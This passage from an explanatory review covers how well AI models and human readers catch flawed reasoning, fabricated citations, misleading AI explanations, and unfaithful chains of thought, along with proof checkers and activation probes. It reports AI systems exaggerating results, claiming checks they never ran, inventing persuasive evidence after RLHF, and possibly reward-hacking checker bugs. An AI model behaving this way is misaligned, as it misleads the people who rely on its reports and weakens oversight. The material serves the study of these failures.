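Models also noticed problems in both designs but misjudged which problem mattered most. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each mistake was. The reasons the models gave may not reflect how they chose, so correcting one of these mistakes might not change a model's choice.

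The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more help on 896 of the harder pairs. Telling the models that one design contained a flaw improved their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw improved it further. Many of the errors therefore came from not looking for the right problem or not taking it seriously enough, rather than from a lack of knowledge. A real reviewer does not get such hints, but both models also did better when they received a separate review of each design, with problems sorted by severity, without being told that one had been altered.

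Reviewers usually see only one version of an experiment, which makes the task harder. Models favored the original design less often when they scored each version separately from 0 to 100 than when they compared the two directly. Accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points, to 68.8% for Opus 5, where guessing would give 50%. Direct comparison does not always help, since GPT-4o was less accurate when it compared two versions in ReFACT, a test of science answers.

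### Filtered pairs and doubtful flaws

The 78–79% does not estimate how often models would catch flaws in ordinary research. Ebadian and colleagues made the test harder by removing pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders. Real proposals can be harder in other ways, since they may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version for comparison.

Some of the planted flaws may also not be real flaws. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, including many that strong models had got wrong. After adjusting for this selection, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs in the main test are valid, plus or minus about 5 points. In most of the doubtful cases, the reviewer agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse.

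A model that was right on every valid pair and guessed on the rest would score about 90% (0.86 + 0.14 × 0.25). The best models are therefore about 11 points below a realistic maximum, though they are 21 points below a perfect score. The pairs they missed are also more likely to be doubtful. Reviewers judged only 66% of the pairs valid when three strong models all failed, compared with 93% when all three succeeded.

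Only one person reviewed each pair, and the reviewers knew that one of the designs had been altered. Their answers are therefore useful for checking the test, but not as a human baseline for the models' scores.

### Reports by AI researchers

AI systems now also run experiments and write up the results. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests them in simulated versions of real laboratories, where the researchers know the true answers. In a sample of 126 runs, 43 produced a correct report, 69 produced a plausible but wrong one, 6 produced an incomplete one and 8 produced no report.

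The sample deliberately included more failed runs than successful ones, so it doesn't show how often AI research is wrong. The failures in it were seldom obvious, since wrong reports far outnumbered incomplete or missing ones. But the "plausible but wrong" group also includes reports that left a main question open even though the researchers knew the answer. Some of those reports may have described their uncertainty accurately.

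An AI model doing research can also exaggerate a real but small result. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models overstated their results when they wrote up their own research.

A report's polish is a poor guide to how well it has been checked. *Theorist Toolbox* describes three attempts to use AI on the same problem in economic theory. The most polished result came from a single model with no numerical checks. In another attempt, one model tried to refute another's claims, which exposed three false ones, including a claim that a system of payments would balance its budget. The third attempt used a team of agents and produced the least polished text, partly because it flagged the steps it had not proved. One person ran all three attempts on a single problem, but the results suggest that readers should look for a record of checks instead of judging by the prose.

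### AI in peer review

Journals and conferences are starting to use AI in their checks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They describe AI tools that assist individual reviewers and a large trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. They caution that a review can be helpful or sound human without being a reliable judgement of the research.

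The largest experiment in this area tested AI feedback on reviews rather than on papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that received 11,603 submissions. To reduce the number of uninformative reviews, an AI system commented on more than 20,000 of them, and reviewers could revise their text or ignore the comments. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, which played no part in decisions about papers.

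Like meta-verification, this gives feedback on the critic, but its main purpose was not to check whether each alleged fault existed. A reviewer could respond to the feedback by making a false objection clearer and more specific. The trial is good evidence about how AI feedback affects the writing of reviews, but testing whether it helps reviewers catch unfounded claims would require papers with known errors.

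An AI reviewer that spots a problem may not act on it. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers often raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers and still accepted them.

### Fabricated citations

Invented references are among the easiest unfounded claims to check, yet many survive publication. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. They searched databases for the cited works and used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting problems. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference:

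| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* quotes Topaz on one paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. Topaz also said other papers were already citing some of the fabricated references.

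The timing points to AI writing tools, but the audit could not determine the cause. Practical Neurology lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. The audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier. Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed, so the true number could be higher.

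Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* explains that a fake reference can pass a quick reading because it may have the correct format, a relevant title, real researchers' names and a believable date. A program can look up a reference in seconds, and the commentary on the audit recommends that journals do this for every submission.

Such a program would not have caught the false acceptance on problem 8. The cited works existed, but the error concerned what they proved, and finding it meant reading them and understanding the mathematics. If journals screen only for nonexistent references, the unfounded citations that remain will be the ones that take the most work to check.

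## How much do human reviewers catch?

The mathematicians who refereed First Proof were experts looking for errors, unlike most people who read a model's reasoning, who have to decide whether to accept its answer. The human graders in Sun and colleagues' experiment caught about three-quarters of the flawed solutions with right answers. People who are only taking advice often do worse, but how well they do depends largely on whether they can check what the model tells them.

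### Explanations of visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether an explanation helps people notice that a model is wrong. They used RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with one panel missing and ask which of eight panels completes the pattern. A hundred university students, in five groups of 20, each tried ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI system's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. The answer came either by itself or with one of three additions:

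- a written explanation;
- a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the system;
- the system's probability for each of the eight panels.

The researchers measured how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right panel instead. People did this 16.2% of the time with written explanations and 37.5% of the time with probabilities, or about 13 and 30 out of 80 chances. However, the difference across the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

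The comparison has other weaknesses. People working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so those who rightly distrusted the AI probably often picked another wrong panel and got no credit for doubting it. The two groups also saw answers from different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the written explanations and the answers they defended, while the answers with probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, so Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting even without the explanations.

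Overall accuracy was similar, at about 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, because the group given explanations agreed more often with the AI's correct answers (84.2% against 75.8%).

Cohen and colleagues have softened their claims. According to the blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026), they first called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and wrote that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026 they changed the title and removed the word "persuasion". The paper now concludes that the best form of help depends on the task, which fits the results better.

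A smaller experiment in the same paper supports part of the original claim. In it, 27 students answered each puzzle three times:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After also seeing an explanation or heatmap | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The last step made people more confident but no more accurate. The rise in confidence was small, though statistically significant. Some of the rise could have come from considering the puzzle a third time, since nobody did that without an explanation.

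### Explanations of logic questions

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six and wrong on four.

| Help | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
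| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who read the model's explanations did best on every measure, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Their advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. The paper also reports significant differences in recovery, but it gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one may be a copying error.

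An argument for a wrong answer may help people reject it, and one likely reason is that the question and the explanation are both in words. A student can check the model's claim that a passage assumes something by rereading the passage. Checking a written account of a visual pattern takes more effort because the reader has to translate it back into shapes.

This fits a theory that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023. As SmarterArticles describes it, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and their over-reliance on it varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

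Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks also differed in the models, the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Even the most successful group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

### Expertise

Some false claims contradict nothing in front of the reader, who can reject them only by knowing the subject or looking it up. Le Guellec and colleagues, including researchers at Lille University Hospital in France, tested doctors on such a claim in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*. Yamashita describes the study for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* (2026).

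In one study, 41 doctors diagnosed brain MRI scans with help from a language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that does not exist, as the most likely diagnosis. Eighteen doctors (44%) added it to their own list of possible diagnoses.

The article's headline, that 44% of trainee doctors "trusted" the disease, is too strong. Of the 18 who listed it, 15 still put the correct diagnosis first and the invented one second or third. The 18 doctors' median confidence in the invented disease was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The model's help raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%. Those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

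Doctors with more training in neuroradiology (the reading of brain and nerve scans) were more likely to reject the disease. Of the 26 with six months' training or less, 18 (69%) listed it, compared with none of the 15 with more training. The difference is large, but with only 15 doctors in the second group, the true rate among such doctors could still be well above zero. The result also concerns only one kind of error. A specialist who recognises that a disease is unfamiliar may still miss a bad argument for diagnosing a real one.

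Inexperienced readers may also get worse advice from a model. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a study by Schramm and colleagues in which 12 readers at three levels of experience each interpreted 40 brain scans. More experienced readers gave the model better descriptions, so its suggestions were more accurate. Less experienced readers gained more from the model's help, but they may also be less able to catch its mistakes.

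### Access to sources

A reader without the necessary knowledge could check the model's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 dermatology doctors used such sources. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone. After each one, they saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

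Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also gave up 23 right ones. The effect of CORA's advice varied greatly with what the doctors thought of its sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

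Doctors had reason to give weight to the citations. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated the question thought at least one source supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a source that appeared to support a wrong answer made doctors much more likely to accept it.

The last row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the study cannot show that the citations caused the difference. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, although the researchers told them to judge the two separately. Every doctor also saw the citations, so we don't know whether they would have done better or worse with CORA's answer alone.

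### Time and training on human approval

A reader may have the source but not enough time to read it. In the best-known experiment on persuasive wrong answers, Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a story (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

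Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human approval. Usually, people rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues asked whether this improves a model's answers or only makes them more convincing.

The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice, and either a general reward model or one made for the task scored it. In the second, the model wrote programs and was rewarded based on whether they passed two simple tests. The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, and ten students with programming experience had ten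 minutes to judge each program.

| | Rise in human approval | False acceptances before training | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely rose. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers misjudged the story answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

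The judges put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran more tests on them. But the outputs had become harder to fault. The original model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, while the trained model's were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. In one example, a judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, and many passed all the tests the judges wrote.

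Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, finding that the training code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on how correct it sounded.

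Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn the task, but it probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

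Wen's team stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that developers often have to shorten texts in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human raters who have no time to read it. The second point fairly describes hurried raters, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

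Nobody on either side has repeated the human part of the study with a corrected model. The measurements still show that people can become much worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained with rewards for convincing text, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is less affected because the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

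The experiment also doesn't show how much extra time would help, because Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers to the story questions, so people can answer them given enough time. But those people were not reading a persuasive case for the wrong answer. A medical review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, says that users are more likely to accept false output when they lack the expertise or time to check it. This is plausible, but the review did not measure the effect of time either.

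### Forming a view first

A reader who answers the question before seeing the model's answer can compare the two. In the three-step puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. Each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 42%. For example, if people with a confidence of 3 switched half the time, those with a confidence of 4 would switch about 37% of the time.

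Cohen and colleagues point out that their result does not show better judgement. Resisting the AI is useful only when the AI is wrong, and a confident person may be mistaken.

The dermatologists also answered first. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time, so an independent view gave them only partial protection against being misled. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start of the same task, so they provide no direct evidence that forming a view first helps people catch more errors, though it does leave a record of when the model changed their minds.

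### Agreement between annotators

To measure how much reviewers catch, someone must decide which responses are confabulated, and people do not always agree. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three cognitive science students label 608 responses from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were designed to provoke confabulation, which the researchers defined as presenting unsupported, fabricated or misleading information as fact. They classed 359 responses (59%) as confabulated.

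The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if annotators agree perfectly and close to 0 if they agree no more than chance. It was 0.605 for a single annotator. At that level, two annotators would disagree on roughly one response in five. The average of all three annotators' labels was more reliable, at 0.821.

Agreement was much higher in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition to detect false output from language models. Two annotators labelled the responses of 17 models, and their agreement ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure that also corrects for chance. They could compare each response with verified answers and supporting evidence, and they had a clear rule for borderline cases. A wrong answer counted as a hallucination if the model stated it as fact, but only as an error if the model expressed doubt.

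The verified answers probably explain much of the difference, though the studies also used different questions and definitions. Without a verified answer, people can disagree even about whether a program works. When Wen and colleagues compared different people's verdicts on the same programs, the correlation was only 0.63.

High agreement on facts also does not mean that people would agree about reasoning. The annotators in both confabulation studies judged whether a model had presented something false or unsupported as fact, not whether its stated reason had produced its answer.

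## What can be checked without trusting the written argument?

Anyone can multiply 13 by 17 and get 221, however well the argument that uses this fact is written. Fluent writing can't affect the results of several other checks either. Proof checkers, test runs, repeated experiments and cited sources help to show whether an argument is sound. Researchers have to change the prompt or look inside the model to find out whether a stated reason is faithful. Neither kind of check can replace the other. For example, a proof checker would accept the factorisation of 221 even if the model had decided to agree with the user before it looked for any factors.

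### Proof checkers

A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists several programs for this, of which Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. It works roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, with definitions of all its terms.
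2. A person or a model writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems.

A proof assistant's kernel rejects the whole proof if any step fails. In the First Proof tests, models often justified the hardest step with only a phrase such as "standard arguments", which the kernel would not accept. An author can still leave a gap by marking it with the keyword "sorry" or by adding the missing claim as an axiom, so a reader should check the proof for both.

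Formal proofs used to be slow to write. According to Hales, formally proving the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI models can now do most of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem containing 13 million lines that AI wrote in 11 days.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Formal checking can also find errors in arguments that experts have long accepted. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list is complete. It fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

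Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite this proof in Lean. After 24 days they had 43.1 million lines of code and a complete proof. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy.

The most substantial problem concerned a key result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding a flaw in a published argument for it and taking a different route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians had therefore relied on a bad argument for a correct conclusion, which is the kind of error that Sun and colleagues' AI graders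 often missed.

None of the errors overturned the classification, so the experts were right to believe it, even though some of the written steps did not support it. The kernel also can't identify which published steps are wrong. When it rejects a step, the error may be in the paper or in the translation, and someone has to work out which.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean can check that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that this theorem is the one its author intended, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) warn.

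The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is at least 3. The Lean version leaves out "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. A version in which *a*, *b* and *c* all had to be odd would be true and easy to prove, since two odd numbers add up to an even one. The kernel would accept the proof, and a reader told only that "Fermat's Last Theorem" had passed Lean would be misled.

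Papers and their Lean files do not always match. OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included 290 theorems with Lean code, and the Xena Project found that in about 38 cases the code did not include even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything in the papers, but a hurried reader could easily assume that it did.

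Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family. An AI-generated library supplies them. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and argues that the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's proof works.

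This is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that covers more groups makes the theorem easier to prove.

A correct formal statement can also be described wrongly. *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind pages on its own website, Artificial Wasteland. Six different kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

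### A checked theorem with a wrong proof

A Lean proof does not necessarily confirm the written proof that it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the formula

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are never negative in that range. At *x* = 0, however, this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

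They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof. The model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted it because the theorem is true, but the user's own argument was still wrong. Astra similarly supplied mathematics that the student had not written when it graded the solution about Jeff's toy vehicles.

Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function. The closest result in the Lean code uses five and reaches its bound by a different argument. The theorem holds either way. The researchers point out that the Lean code does not verify the paper's lemma, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse it, but they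 do not claim that the lemma is false.

The researchers also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. No method can therefore always work, but particular papers may still be checkable. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes when the researchers asked it to look for mismatches in that lemma.

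### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the false proof to a missing check in Lean's kernel. The proof also got past a second, independent checker called nanoda because of an unrelated bug. That bug had already been fixed, but the proof had been tested on a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a report.

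Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile, having never heard of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some examples. An OpenAI system searched the kernel for more bugs, and nanoda, a second checker, caught every one that the system found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anyone had believed.

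Lean now comes with four additional kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that Claude, under close human supervision, proved that one of them is consistent, meaning it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel checked this proof, so the guarantee is partly circular. Faults could also remain in the software that turns a kernel into a running program, which is why Lean includes a version written in another programming language.

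An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug, since the Collatz bug was reachable only by sending unusual code directly to the kernel. A model rewarded for accepted proofs is a greater concern, because reward hacking could lead it to such bugs. Even so, for readers of an ordinary Lean proof, a wrong theorem statement is probably a bigger risk than a faulty kernel.

### Running code and repeating experiments

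Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tried. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, it will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of exposing the fault requires about 3,000 tests.

A proof can cover every input. De Moura describes an AI system that converted zlib, a library for compressing data, into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under about a gigabyte returns the original. But this theorem would also be true of a program that only copied its input. Someone still has to decide which properties matter and test or prove each one.

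The reviewer also has to be able to run the code. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled. Code may also stop working when Lean is updated. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version, so an author should record which version they used.

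Repeating an experiment can show that a reported result was a fluke or that nobody obtained it. This is useful with models, which sometimes report checks they did not carry out. But repeating an experiment can't show that it supports the conclusion. For example, if a model saw the test data during training, its score will be just as inflated when the test is repeated.

A reviewer who suspects a flaw in an experiment learns more by changing the suspect part than by repeating the whole experiment exactly. Chandna and colleagues, for example, restored the full text of the stories that had been cut short in Wen and colleagues' training. An exact repeat of that training would have cut the stories short again and might well have given the same result.

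### Opening the cited sources

Readers can search for a cited paper to check whether it exists, and search the source text to catch invented quotations like those that critics wrote in debate training. It is harder to check whether the paper supports the claim, as with the false acceptance on problem 8 of First Proof's second batch.

The source may also be wrong. Before Axiom's project, someone who looked up the Unbalanced Group Theorem would have found a real paper that stated the theorem and appeared to prove it. A citation to that paper would have passed any check short of going through the proof.

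### Asking the model

All these checks concern soundness. The simplest check of faithfulness, asking the model about its reasoning, may give an unreliable answer, as it did when Claude said it used the schoolbook method to add 36 and 59.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether models recognise their own reasoning. They altered half of the chains of thought from four large open-weight models, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked whether it had. The models usually did only slightly better than chance. On two of the three question sets, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain.

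The models were no better at finding changes in their own chains of reasoning than in those of other models. When told that one step was missing or reworded, they located the change only a few percent of the time, though they found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. The researchers could not edit the reasoning of the leading closed models, which might do better. For the models tested, the statement "this is how I reasoned" would be weak evidence of how the model reasoned.

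### Probes for rationalisation

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for post-hoc rationalisation in models' internal activations instead. They used the paired-prompt test to label their examples, asking each question without a hint and then with a hint at each possible answer. If the hint suggests B, the labels work like this:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
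|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

A reader who sees the model answer B can rule out "resistant". Telling "motivated" from "aligned" is harder, because in both cases the model gives the hinted answer and argues for it. To test for hidden influence, the researchers removed chains that contained obvious words such as "expert" or "metadata", except where the hint was an answer already attributed to the model.

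The probe reads the list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next as it processes a token. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained some probes on the numbers from just before the model began its reasoning, and others on the numbers from the end of the reasoning. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the full text, told it what the hint was, and asked whether the probed model would have answered differently without the hint.

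The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, although the model had not yet written anything. The late probes outperformed GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B but by a smaller margin for Llama-3.1-8B.

In a harder version of the early test, the probes had to distinguish motivated cases from both of the other kinds. Their AUC was 65–82%, which is the chance that a probe scores a random motivated case higher than a random case of another kind. Guessing would give 50%. The probes found a real signal, but they would make many mistakes if someone used them to decide whether an individual answer was motivated.

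The comparison also favours the probes. GPT-5-nano is a small, cheap model with no special training for the task, while the probes were trained on labelled answers to as many as 3,200 questions per dataset. A stronger reader might do better. All three models tested were small, and all the questions were multiple choice.

A probe's need for labels may be its most serious limit. To label a case, researchers must know about the hint and be able to remove it, and anyone who can do that can ask the question again without the hint. A probe would be most useful when nobody knows what influenced the model, for example when the influence was a remark buried in a long conversation. Mirtaheri and Belkin say such cases still need testing.

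### Writing on after the answer is settled

A model may keep reasoning on the page even though its answer will not change. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- a probe read the model's activations up to that point;
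- the model itself had to answer immediately;
- another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported any answer it had indicated.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, while the written reasoning gave no answer until later. In one case, R1 was asked about the phrase "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

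On the much harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast with easier questions was sharp for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. These results support the objection that easy questions make written reasoning look less useful than it is on hard ones.

Boppana and colleagues call the unnecessary reasoning performative. When they stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the later text therefore didn't affect the answer, though some of it probably did.

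One of the paper's examples shows that a probe's early prediction can change, even when its confidence is high. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 R1 identified the correct version, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Someone who had looked only at the probe when it was at 90% might have dismissed the rest of the reasoning as being for show.

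### How internal checks can mislead

A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property it is meant to measure. Sun and colleagues' first probe may have learned to predict a grader's verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes might partly detect doubt, since a model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway with a hint. They acknowledge they do not know which features the probes use or whether those features cause the rationalisation.

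A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin used the activations at the end of the reasoning to identify which option the hint had suggested, with over 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma. The accuracy remained high even when the model had not followed the hint, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer.

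Failing to find a signal is also weak evidence. In Boppana and colleagues' study, probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, but probes that combined activations from the whole text succeeded on the same task. A reviewer who had tried only the first kind could have concluded that the activations did not yet contain the answer.

The researchers also could not reliably establish whether changes in the text came before or after changes inside the model. On MMLU questions, R1 tended to write second thoughts after the probe's prediction shifted, but GPT-OSS-120B tended to write them before. The pattern depended on how large a shift and how many steps the researchers chose to count.

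Experiments that alter a model's activations give stronger evidence of a cause. For example, when Ou inserted a topic into the activations, the model's poems changed to match. But these experiments show what an alteration can do, which may differ from what happened when the model produced an ordinary answer.

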